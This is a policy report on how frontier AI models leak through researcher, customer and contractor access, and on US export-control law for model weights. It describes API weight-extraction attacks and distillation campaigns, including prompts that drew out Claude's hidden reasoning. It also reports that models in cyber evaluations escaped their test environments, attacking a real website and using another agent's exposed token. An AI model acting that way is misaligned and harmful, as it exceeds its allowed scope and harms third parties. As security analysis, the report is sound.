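Attackers have also become harder to place in RAND's classes, which are based on staff and money. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If AI does part of the work, an individual hacker may manage an operation that needed ten professionals in 2024. The budgets in the table are therefore probably too high for 2026, and a university that could resist individual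 hackers in 2024 may be less safe now, even with the same defenses.

Developers still largely choose their own level of protection. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven US security regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and concluded that standards will probably be uneven across the AI industry if the government leaves security to market forces. This complicates any comparison with universities, because a badly run AI company could be less secure than a well-run university laboratory.

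*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the largest addition to RAND's analysis, examines how a developer could lose the techniques and design knowledge that make its models better. It identifies 44 ways, most of which also apply to weights. A weights file is enormous and can stay on a few servers, but a technique may be short enough to explain in a brief conversation. Workshop participants worried most about human contact, including employees who reveal too much in casual talk or at conferences. Some routes, such as exposed passwords and indiscreet former employees, looked feasible even for amateurs.

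A researcher can leak only what the developer has revealed. Someone with API credits sees the model's answers and learns little about how the developer trained it. The risk is real when an outside evaluator receives internal design documents along with access to the weights. Securing the computer is not enough in that case, because the evaluator will remember some of what was in the documents.

### What a model's answers reveal

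*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an ordinary API customer could recover some of a commercial model's weights. The researchers targeted the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next piece of text. They also tried to find the model's width, meaning how many internal numbers feed into that layer, because it gives a clue to the model's overall size.

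The team first tested its attack on six models with public weights, so that it could check the results. For five of them, its estimate of the width was within one of the correct value. For the smallest GPT-2, it found 757 instead of the official 768, and further analysis showed that the model effectively used only 757 dimensions. The team then attacked five OpenAI models, with OpenAI's permission.

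The attack found the correct width of all five models, as OpenAI confirmed. It also recovered the final layer of two small models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. The copies were nearly exact, apart from a mathematical transformation that the attack could not determine. Finding the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost about $200 and $800. The team estimated that extracting their full final layers would cost about $2,000 and $8,000 but chose not to, to protect the weights. It deleted the data it had taken from OpenAI's models.

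A $50,000 research grant would have paid for the most expensive of these attacks six times over. But the layer is a small part of the model. In the 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA, the equivalent layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers behind it and no immediate practical use for what they had taken. They estimated that the attack takes up to 20 million requests for ada's final layer and up to 400 million for GPT-3.5's, which would leave a conspicuous record in the developer's logs.

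The team warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues had found the same weakness independently, so a less friendly group could have found it too. A developer can close this kind of leak once it learns of one, but doing so can restrict API options that honest users find useful, such as those that keep a model's answers to a fixed format. Bucknall and Trager had also asked for researchers to have output probabilities, which made the attack cheaper. A developer that gives researchers more detailed outputs than the public gets would need to check whether those outputs make the attack practical again.

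Earlier experiments copied whole networks almost exactly, but only small ones of a simple type. Carlini and colleagues explain that those methods do not scale to commercial language models, which are far larger and have a different design. A model's answers can also reveal training data. Hurel and colleagues cite work that recovered some from GPT-2, but neither this nor the copying of small networks comes close to copying a frontier model.

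Distillation is harder to dismiss because it does not require the original weights. How well it works is the most important open question about access through an API. Carlini and colleagues asked whether attacks like theirs add any danger beyond distillation, but did not settle the question. RAND's experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain, and their views on recovering weights from answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Several developers have publicly accused rivals of distilling their models, but accusations do not show how much ability the rivals gained. A useful measurement would compare the rival's model before and after training on a known number of the original model's answers, because a model that was already strong may have gained little from them.

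### A research grant compared with a weights file

Anthropic's science program offers up to $50,000 in credits per project. API prices are per token, which is a word or part of a word, and differ between models. At an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens, a researcher who spent all the credits on collecting answers would get 2 billion tokens. RAND counts about four tokens to three words, so this is about 1.5 billion words, or about 9 gigabytes of text at six bytes per word, including the space.

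A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. The text the grant would buy at the higher price is less than half of one percent of that size. At $5 per million tokens, the grant would buy 45 gigabytes, or about 2%. Both amounts would be lower in practice because the credits also have to pay for prompts. OpenAI's $1,000 grant would buy 180 megabytes at the higher price.

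These percentages do not measure how much of the model's ability has leaked. Nine gigabytes of answers is a large set of examples for teaching another model one skill, such as writing a certain kind of code. But the answers cover only what the researcher thought to ask about, while a weights file contains everything the model can do, including abilities the developer has not yet discovered.

The thief also has no credit limit and can keep using the model for as long as they can buy computing power. RAND identified only two other things a thief needs to use stolen weights: computing power and the model's architecture, which can perhaps be worked out from the weights. It estimated in 2024 that the computing would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, $50,000 would produce at least 10 billion tokens, five times as much as the grant in the example, with no filters or monitoring.

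How quickly someone could copy a model's outputs or weights depends on the limits that developers set. At 100 tokens a second, one continuous stream of answers would use up the grant in 231 days. Fifty streams at once would use it up in under five days, so collecting outputs is slow only if the developer limits how many requests an account can make. Copying the weights file over an unrestricted connection of one gigabit a second would take about four and a half hours.

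Limits on outgoing data can also slow the theft of weights. With a cap of one megabyte a second, the same file would take 23 days to transfer, but more than 160,000 words of answers could still go out every second. Some of RAND's experts thought such caps extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Disruption is a reasonable concern for interpretability research, because recording the activations of just one layer of the largest LLaMA model takes about 16 kilobytes per token, more than 3,000 times as much as the text itself. A cap that chat users never notice could make this research very slow, and raising it for researchers would also make the weights easier to steal.

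The other difference is that the developer logs what an API account does and can cut it off. This protects less against a grant holder than against an ordinary customer, because a researcher with $50,000 to spend is expected to send many requests. The developer would have to compare the requests with the research proposal to notice misuse. Cutting off the account would stop further collection, but the researcher would keep any answers already saved.

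A stolen weights file is permanent in a stronger sense because it can keep producing new answers, but its value declines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, training an equally capable model from scratch two years later would take one-eighth of the original computing power. The thief would still have had the model while few others could build one.

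The number of bytes a reduced-safeguard endpoint outputs is a poor measure of the danger. Instructions for a cyberattack may take up only a few kilobytes and cost less than a dollar to generate, and the developer might discover the problem in its logs only after the harm was done.

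## Reported leaks from restricted model releases

Between 2022 and 2026, people without permission gained access to at least four models that developers had offered only to selected users. The weights of three spread online. The fourth stayed on its developer's servers, but a small group found a way to use it. Stable Diffusion and LLaMA leaked after their developers released them to researchers, but no academic is known to have leaked either.

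### Stable Diffusion and LLaMA

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions, in two stages, starting with researchers. 80 Level's *Developers of Stable Diffusion Release the AI's Code* reported that researchers could get the weights only on request and only for academic research, as a precaution against misuse. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Stability AI published the code for everyone, left hosting of the weights to the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and promised a public release soon.

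The weights leaked before that release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the case to 17 August and describes users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, making pornographic fakes of celebrities with the leaked model. The entry relies on a single news article, although ActuIA also reported a leak before the public release. Stability AI published the model on 22 August (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*), so the leak made it public only about five days early.

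Nobody has named the source of the leak. Approved researchers had the weights, but so did the model's developers at Stability AI, Runway and LMU Munich. A university therefore helped develop the model, and universities were also among the institutions that could apply for a copy.

The LLaMA leak did more damage to Meta's plans because Meta had not intended to publish the weights at all. On 24 February 2023, Meta began taking applications for access to LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Academics and people in government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply. Meta promised to decide case by case, and granted access under a license that limited recipients to noncommercial research.

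The leak came within a week. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) reported that a 4chan user called "llamanon" posted the smallest and largest models on a Thursday, which would be 2 March. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dated the post to the Friday. The post contained a torrent link, which lets people download files from one another's computers. A researcher compared the leaked files with Meta's official version and found them identical, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Someone also asked Meta, on its code page, to add the torrent link.

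Meta responded with copyright claims. VICE's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described a takedown request that got one user's copy removed from the code-sharing site GitHub. But a torrent has no central host that Meta could ask to delete the files. *Runaway LLaMA*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that one person soon had the largest model running on a single high-end graphics processor and another had a smaller version running on a laptop. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model that was still fairly closed to the public but open to any malicious person who looked for it.

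### How strictly Meta vetted researchers

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of a US Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak. Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had chosen and checked them, and what safeguards it had used to stop the model from spreading. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2023), which announced the letter, said the vetting and safeguards appeared "minimal".

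The senators may well have been right that Meta's vetting was poor, but their letter is weak evidence of it. They asked for the facts that would have settled the question, and seem to have judged the vetting largely by how quickly the model leaked. A fast leak does not prove that the checks were poor, because even if Meta had approved a thousand people after careful interviews, one of them could still have uploaded the files on the first evening.

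There are other hints that Meta was not very selective. *Runaway LLaMA* mentions Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user who turned LLaMA into a chatbot that people prompted to produce hate speech. Ortega said the copy was a legitimate download. An engineer who posts as shawwn told a reporter on 6 March that their copy came from Facebook, not from 4chan. Either could have qualified through an industry laboratory, but if both were telling the truth, Meta itself was supplying copies to people who were not obviously academics.

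The license was a bigger weakness than the vetting. Each person Meta approved received a complete copy of the model, and only their agreement to the license kept them from sharing it. Hawley and Blumenthal asked whether Meta had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own computers instead. Either would have let Meta approve the same people without giving them the model files.

### Whether an academic leaked LLaMA

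The news reports from March 2023 give a pseudonym for the person who posted the torrent but no real name or employer. That person may have received the files from someone else. Meta said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but did not say whether anyone had succeeded. The leak could have come from a professor, a student, an engineer at a company or someone who lied on the application form.

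Stanford researchers were more careful with Alpaca, a chatbot they trained from LLaMA. *Runaway LLaMA* reported that they withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Withholding them protected little because anyone could already download LLaMA itself, but this is the only documented example here of how an academic team handled a sensitive version of the model.

Hurel and colleagues class the LLaMA leak as accidental exposure. That fits Meta's role, since Meta did not mean to release the weights to everyone, but the uploader must have acted deliberately to prepare a torrent, share the files and advertise the link on a message board. Meta also called the copy an "unauthorized distribution" in its takedown request. If the source was an approved recipient, the leak was diversion, or something closer to theft by deception if the source lied to get approval.

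Whether a leak is labeled accidental or deliberate matters because the remedies differ. Better storage and training help prevent accidents such as leaving a folder open, but they would have done little to stop someone who wanted the public to have LLaMA. Such people are easy to find in AI research, where many believe that models should be open.

### A customer's employee and a contractor

A leak from Mistral, a French AI company, came from a customer. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of an unfamiliar language model on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Testers found that it performed nearly as well as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on one benchmark. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon said that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms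 leak of new open source AI model*.

The leaked copy was quantized, meaning someone had rounded its weights to make the files smaller. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognize its own model or a particular copy. Mensch did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer. Developers can trace a leak if they mark each recipient's copy differently, but they can't undo the leak.

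Mistral reacted mildly to the leak. It had built the model quickly from Meta's Llama 2 so that a few customers could start work, and Mensch said the company had made good progress since then. He left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution" and did not demand that the files come down. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* also found no sign that the company planned to remove them. Mistral did not publish its agreement with the customer, so outsiders cannot tell what the employee had promised or how long the customer had held the files.

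The leak of Claude Mythos Preview was different because the users gained access to the model but not its weights. Two weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly since. Bloomberg's evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration.

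Someone employed at one of Anthropic's contractors was reportedly involved in unauthorized access to the company's restricted Mythos model. *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the problem extended beyond it. The users described themselves as curious and reportedly did not carry out cyberattacks. By late April, according to VKTR, Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had ended their access or whether they had used the model's hacking abilities.

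A developer can cut off a user's access to a hosted model only if it notices that user. In this case, the group reportedly still had access after two weeks, and the public learned of it from someone who talked to a reporter.

Anthropic had offered Mythos to about 50 organizations. David Lindner, a security executive quoted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), estimated that thousands of people at those organizations probably had access, and thought a leak was bound to happen. The chance of a leak does rise with the number of people who have access. If each person had a one in 1,000 chance of letting somebody else in, a laboratory of 20 people would have about a 2% chance of at least one leak, while a group of 1,000 would have about a 63% chance. A small academic program could therefore be safer than a large corporate one, even if academics were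 several times more careless than corporate engineers.

### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

Developers reported far larger losses through distillation, in which one model is trained on another's ordinary answers. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models. OpenAI said it had found "new, obfuscated methods" for getting around its defenses, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Just Security reported that OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had developed such methods. In written testimony to the same committee, Mahmood (2026) noted that Google, Anthropic and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

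Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave more detail, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and an answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it from resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced those Anthropic banned.

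Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched Moonshot's activity to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic later reported much larger figures. In June it told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to the Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (蕃新聞, 2026). That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy office worker might send. A single account can therefore look ordinary, so a developer has to notice that thousands of accounts are behaving alike.

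*Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, 151 million of them linked to Alibaba between May and July. The June figure covers part of the same period, so adding the two would probably count some exchanges twice. Some campaigns tricked Claude into revealing its detailed reasoning, which Anthropic normally shows users only in summary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says one distillation case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model.

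The companies making these accusations compete with the accused and want governments to act, but US security agencies have since backed their claims. In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their AI development. Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. For example, it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, although both came out later that year. The broad charge is credible, but it is uncertain how much the copying improved any Chinese model.

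### Whether distillers used academic accounts

Anthropic is the only developer whose statement links distillation to academic channels. In February it said it had strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it called "the pathways most commonly exploited for setting up fraudulent accounts". This is the most direct evidence in these cases that research access attracts abuse.

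However, this is evidence about impostors, since a fraudulent educational account is one opened by someone pretending to be a student or teacher. Anthropic did not accuse any real academic of passing on access. It also did not say how many of the 24,000 accounts were educational, whether any received research credits, or which security research programs it meant. Startups were on the same list. Developers probably offer all three groups discounts or special terms and find it hard to check who they are.

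The advisory's summary describes commercial routes: developers' own APIs, cloud providers, resellers and premium subscriptions that whole teams shared. Some of the accused companies can also buy access openly, so they have little need to recruit an academic to get it. According to 蕃新聞, OpenAI and Google confirmed in July that they served Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

A research grant could still cover the cost of a small distillation campaign. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per answer and $25 per million tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 answers would have cost $3,750, less than Anthropic's largest science grant of $50,000. MiniMax's 13 million would have cost $325,000. Developers therefore can't assume that a small grant poses no risk, though heavy use alone doesn't prove theft.

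Defenses against distillation may harm honest researchers. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts that concentrate on one ability, and a scientist measuring how well Claude solves chemistry problems might send such prompts. The three US agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. A company that did this to a researcher by mistake could spoil a study without the researcher finding out. Developers could reduce this risk by telling their detection teams which approved projects expect heavy use.

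### Test environments that failed to contain a model

The models that went beyond their tests in the summer of 2026 had no help from any dishonest person. OpenAI described incidents at Irregular, a company that tests models for cybersecurity risks, and at the UK's AI Security Institute.

Irregular gave OpenAI's models a hacking exercise in what it thought was a closed environment and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, so a model broke into that site, apparently taking it for part of the test. Irregular paused its evaluations and notified those affected. Meta had a similar problem, also through an independent tester's configuration mistake, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu as *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over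 cybersecurity risks* (2026).

The British institute had connected the models it was testing to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but nobody had told them exactly how they could use the real internet. The institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, and in one of them it used a login token that another developer's AI agent had left exposed online.

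The hosts were a government institute and companies that specialize in this work, which suggests that even experienced organizations can make such mistakes. A university laboratory running the same tests could make them too, and might take longer to notice. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. A research group with no one watching its network might not find out until the owner of a damaged website complained. This is a reason to require monitoring from any organization that hosts a model with its safeguards off.

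### Who held the access

Sorting the cases by source leaves the academic category without a confirmed entry. It also leaves two unknowns that could belong there.

| Case | Who held the access | What got out | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Unknown; perhaps a researcher or one of the model's builders | Weights | About five days before public release |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Unknown; perhaps an approved recipient of any kind | Weights | About a week after applications opened |
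| Mistral, 2024 | Customer's employee | Compressed weights | Not disclosed |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Contractor's employee reportedly involved | Use of the model | Same day as the announcement |
| Distillation, 2026 | Fraudulent customers, some of them posing as educational users | Answers | Within a day for one new model |
| Test incidents, 2026 | Government institute and testing companies | No weights; models acted outside the test | Within days at the British institute |

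Developers' own staff, who don't need a grant or partnership to get access, also belong in the comparison. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing centers. Such information would help a competitor build many models, not only copy one, and few outside researchers ever see anything comparable.

Staff can also expose information by mistake. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that before Anthropic announced Mythos, a security lapse left details about the model in a database that anyone could read. This is a much clearer case of accidental exposure than the LLaMA leak.

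Customers and contractors get more access than academics do, so the table does not show that they are more dangerous. In 2026 the academic programs at OpenAI and Anthropic provided no weights, while Anthropic gave its most dangerous model to companies. With so little to leak, academics would produce few leaks even if they were careless.

The public record probably also overrepresents some sources of leaks. Theft by an employee can lead to criminal charges, which leave a record in court documents. If a student breaks the terms of a research license, the developer and the university may settle the matter privately. Mensch was unusually open in blaming a customer's employee, but even he named neither the person nor the company.

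### Why nobody can calculate a leak rate

A leak rate is the number of leaks divided by the number of people granted access. LLaMA counts as one leak if a single recipient was responsible, but Meta had not disclosed how many people it approved. Nobody outside Meta can therefore say whether the rate was closer to 1% (one leak among 100 recipients) or 0.01% (one among 10,000). Those rates would call for very different policies.

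Counting releases instead of recipients doesn't give a useful leak rate either. Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and Mistral's model leaked, while OpenAI's sharing of GPT-2 and Meta's sharing of OPT-175B produced no known leak. That is three leaks in five releases, but people remember some of these releases because they leaked, and developers have surely shared models with partners many times without anyone writing about it.

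The number of leaks is uncertain too. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because someone posted the models publicly, and the Mythos case because someone spoke to a reporter. A spy or competitor who obtained a copy would keep it secret. Lindner said that if an online forum could breach Mythos, China must already have done so. There is no public evidence of such a breach, but there would be none if it had been kept secret.

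A long record without leaks can still put a limit on the rate. Suppose each grant has the same probability *p* of leaking, and one leak does not make another more likely. The chance of seeing no leaks in *n* grants is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The usual 95% upper limit on the leak rate *p* is the value at which the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* grants falls to 5%. That limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large. If a developer made 300 grants and none leaked, the rate could be as high as 1%. OpenAI's four GPT-2 partners are too few for the approximation, but the exact formula gives 53%, so the absence of leaks among them is compatible with a program in which half of all partners leak.

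The limit assumes that the developer would notice every leak. If the developer detects only a fraction *d* of leaks, the limit rises to about 3/(*nd*). With 300 grants and a one in ten chance of detection, the true rate could be as high as 10%. If the developer never looks for leaks, the clean record provides no evidence about the rate. The limit also assumes that leaks are independent, which can fail when one stolen university password opens several laboratories' accounts.

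Comparing universities with companies takes far more data. Suppose 2% of university grants leaked and 1% of company grants did. To have an 80% chance of finding that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a study would need about 2,300 grants of each kind, even if it detected every leak. Both groups would also need the same access for the same length of time, because a year with a free chatbot account doesn't show how well someone would protect model weights.

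## How export-control law applies to university research and AI models

Violations of US export-control law are a poor measure of leaks because either can occur without the other. A professor can break the law without leaking anything by showing controlled technology to a laboratory member who is a foreign citizen, without the required license. An American student who copies a confidential file for an American friend has leaked it but has not exported it. The law still matters for researcher access because it can determine who in a laboratory may handle a company's model. In June 2026, the US government's use of the law took two models offline worldwide.

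### From a controlled item to a deemed export

The Export Administration Regulations apply mainly to goods, software and technology that have civilian uses but could also help a foreign military. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them, while the State Department has separate rules for weapons. The bureau's *Part 734* applies the regulations to almost everything located in the United States and everything of US origin wherever it is. The exceptions include published information and the content of ordinary university courses.

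Whether exporting an item within this scope requires a license depends on the item's entry on the bureau's control list, the country, the recipient and the intended use. Each entry has a code and its own license requirements. Items without an entry fall into a catch-all category called EAR99 and seldom need a license.

In these regulations, technology means information required to develop, produce or use something. A release happens when a foreign person learns controlled technology by inspecting an item, or through a conversation or document. A release inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats like a shipment to that person's country. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, a guide for the university's researchers, gives examples such as technical training and demonstrations of equipment that reveal controlled details.

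A release to a foreign person counts as a release to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an Indian citizen becomes a British citizen and keeps both passports, so a release to that person counts as a release to the United Kingdom. US green card holders are not foreign persons. Two students from China could therefore have different rights to see the same file, depending on where they later became citizens or permanent residents.

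The regulations also cover passwords. Anyone who shares a login, knowing that the recipient will use it to get controlled technology without authorization, needs the same permission they would need to share the technology itself. However, storing technology abroad is not an export if the owner encrypts it end to end to the required standard and does not deliberately keep it in a country under a US arms embargo.

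Deemed-export rules cover technology and source code (the instructions that programmers write). They exclude object code (the machine-readable version that a computer runs), which is an important exception for AI models.

### Why the research exclusion does not cover a company's weights

Universities rely heavily on the fundamental research exclusion. It exempts from the regulations technology and software that arise during, or result from, fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Research is fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish and share such results and the team has not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Stony Brook tells its researchers that most university work involves no deemed exports, partly because of this exclusion.

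The fundamental research exclusion covers the results of research, but generally not controlled material used to produce them. Suppose a company lends a laboratory the weights of an unpublished model under a confidentiality agreement, and the laboratory writes a paper on how the model stores facts. The paper qualifies for the exclusion, but export law still applies to the weights, because the company made them before the project began and the laboratory has no right to publish them.

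Stony Brook likewise advises researchers to find out how sponsors and vendors classify their proprietary technology before showing it to foreign colleagues. For model weights, the university would depend on the developer for the classification, since the developer knows how it built the model.

Export-control regulations generally do not cover published technology and software, including model weights that a developer posts for anyone to download and pass on. A student from any country can study these weights in a US laboratory without a deemed export.

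The terms of an access agreement can also disqualify a university's own results from the exclusion. A sponsor may review a draft to keep its proprietary information from being revealed, or to protect patent rights if the delay is temporary. But OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 agreements let the company refuse publication on safety grounds, which is not one of the permitted reasons. Results under such a veto appear to fall outside the exclusion until the veto ends. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, says the exclusion also requires that researchers have not accepted citizenship-based restrictions on who may join the team.

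Developers could therefore create a legal problem while trying to improve security. If a company insisted on a US-only team and a right to block publication, the university could lose the exclusion for the whole project. The effect might be small, because results outside the exclusion need a license only if another part of the regulations requires one. But the university would have to check every result, and many universities have policies against such terms.

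A laboratory also loses the exclusion for any result its researchers decide to keep private. If it fine-tunes a model and then withholds that version as too dangerous, the version would be subject to the regulations, even if the laboratory publishes everything else about the project.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a larger rule on AI chips. The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). That was about double the computing used to train the most advanced models at the time, so the entry initially covered none of them.

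The bureau left out open-weight models and any closed model too small to outperform the best open one, so the effective threshold would rise as open models improved. When someone trained an open model further and kept the result secret, the new model was subject to control only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, fine-tuning counted toward the total but collecting the training data did not.

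A typical university project would have been far below that limit. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens would then take

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or about one 600,000th of the limit. The rule would have mattered to academics mainly if a developer gave them a closed model that was already above the threshold.

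In that case, the rule would have been harder on universities than on companies. The bureau exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of organizations based in the United States and 18 other favored countries and territories. An engineer from India with a permanent job at an American developer would have qualified, but a doctoral student from India on a fixed-term stipend might not have, even with the same training and access. This difference comes from the form of employment and is not evidence that students leak more.

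Under the rule, a British university could have received controlled weights without a license if it kept them in a facility that met specified standards for cybersecurity and staff vetting. Most other exports to British institutions would have needed a license. India was outside the favored group of countries, so the bureau would have started from a presumption of denial for a university there.

None of this took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. It had only begun to rescind the rule, though many accounts say that it did so that day. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule "remains legally in effect" until Commerce completed the formal process. Commerce's announcement came in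 two versions, one describing the rescission as "announced" and the other as "initiated". In August 2026, the official online text of the regulations still included a provision on foreign-made model weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which described the rule as never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the bureau removed entry 4E091 but kept some of the rule's chip provisions. For the 18 months before the rescission, a university with a covered model could have broken a rule that the government had publicly promised not to enforce.

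### The June 2026 directive

The government could act against Anthropic without that entry because Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export now requires a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letters are normally secret, and broader public restrictions often follow.

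On 12 June 2026, Commerce sent Anthropic a much wider letter. It required the company to get a license before exporting its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another US company had warned officials about a way around the safeguards that could let people use the models to find software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models.

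Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Even American professors with no foreign students lost access. A university might have been better able to check nationality than the developer, because it keeps visa records for its foreign students and staff. But a developer can use those records only if the university manages the accounts.

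On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the order's license requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Anthropic described the approved organizations as ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which would exclude most academic laboratories. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions at the end of the month.

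### Whether using a hosted model is a release

The order raised the question of whether Anthropic exports a model when a foreign person prompts it and gets an answer. This matters for every academic program with foreign participants. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not. The user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing.

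Earlier opinions on cloud computing support this view. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised companies about customers who run software on a provider's computers. According to Mayer Brown, the bureau has consistently held that remote use is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. A chatbot is similar in the most important respect, because the program stays on the provider's computers and only the output is sent to the user.

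The Commerce Department's best argument for treating access to a model as a transfer is distillation, in which developers train another model on the first model's answers. Developers abroad can gain some of the model's ability this way, so access can resemble a gradual transfer. Anthropic has reported distillation campaigns, so the concern is not only theoretical.

Harvard Law Review responds by citing the deemed-export exception for object code. Giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make chatbot access one. The comparison is weaker for users overseas, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export. Even then,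 the developer sends the user only answers and keeps the program.

The distillation argument also doesn't support a rule as broad as the June order. It could justify requiring a license for a customer who sends millions of similar prompts, but the order covered a foreign student who asked one question. The risk of distillation gives lawmakers good reason to consider a new control, though it does little to justify treating every answer as a copy of the model.

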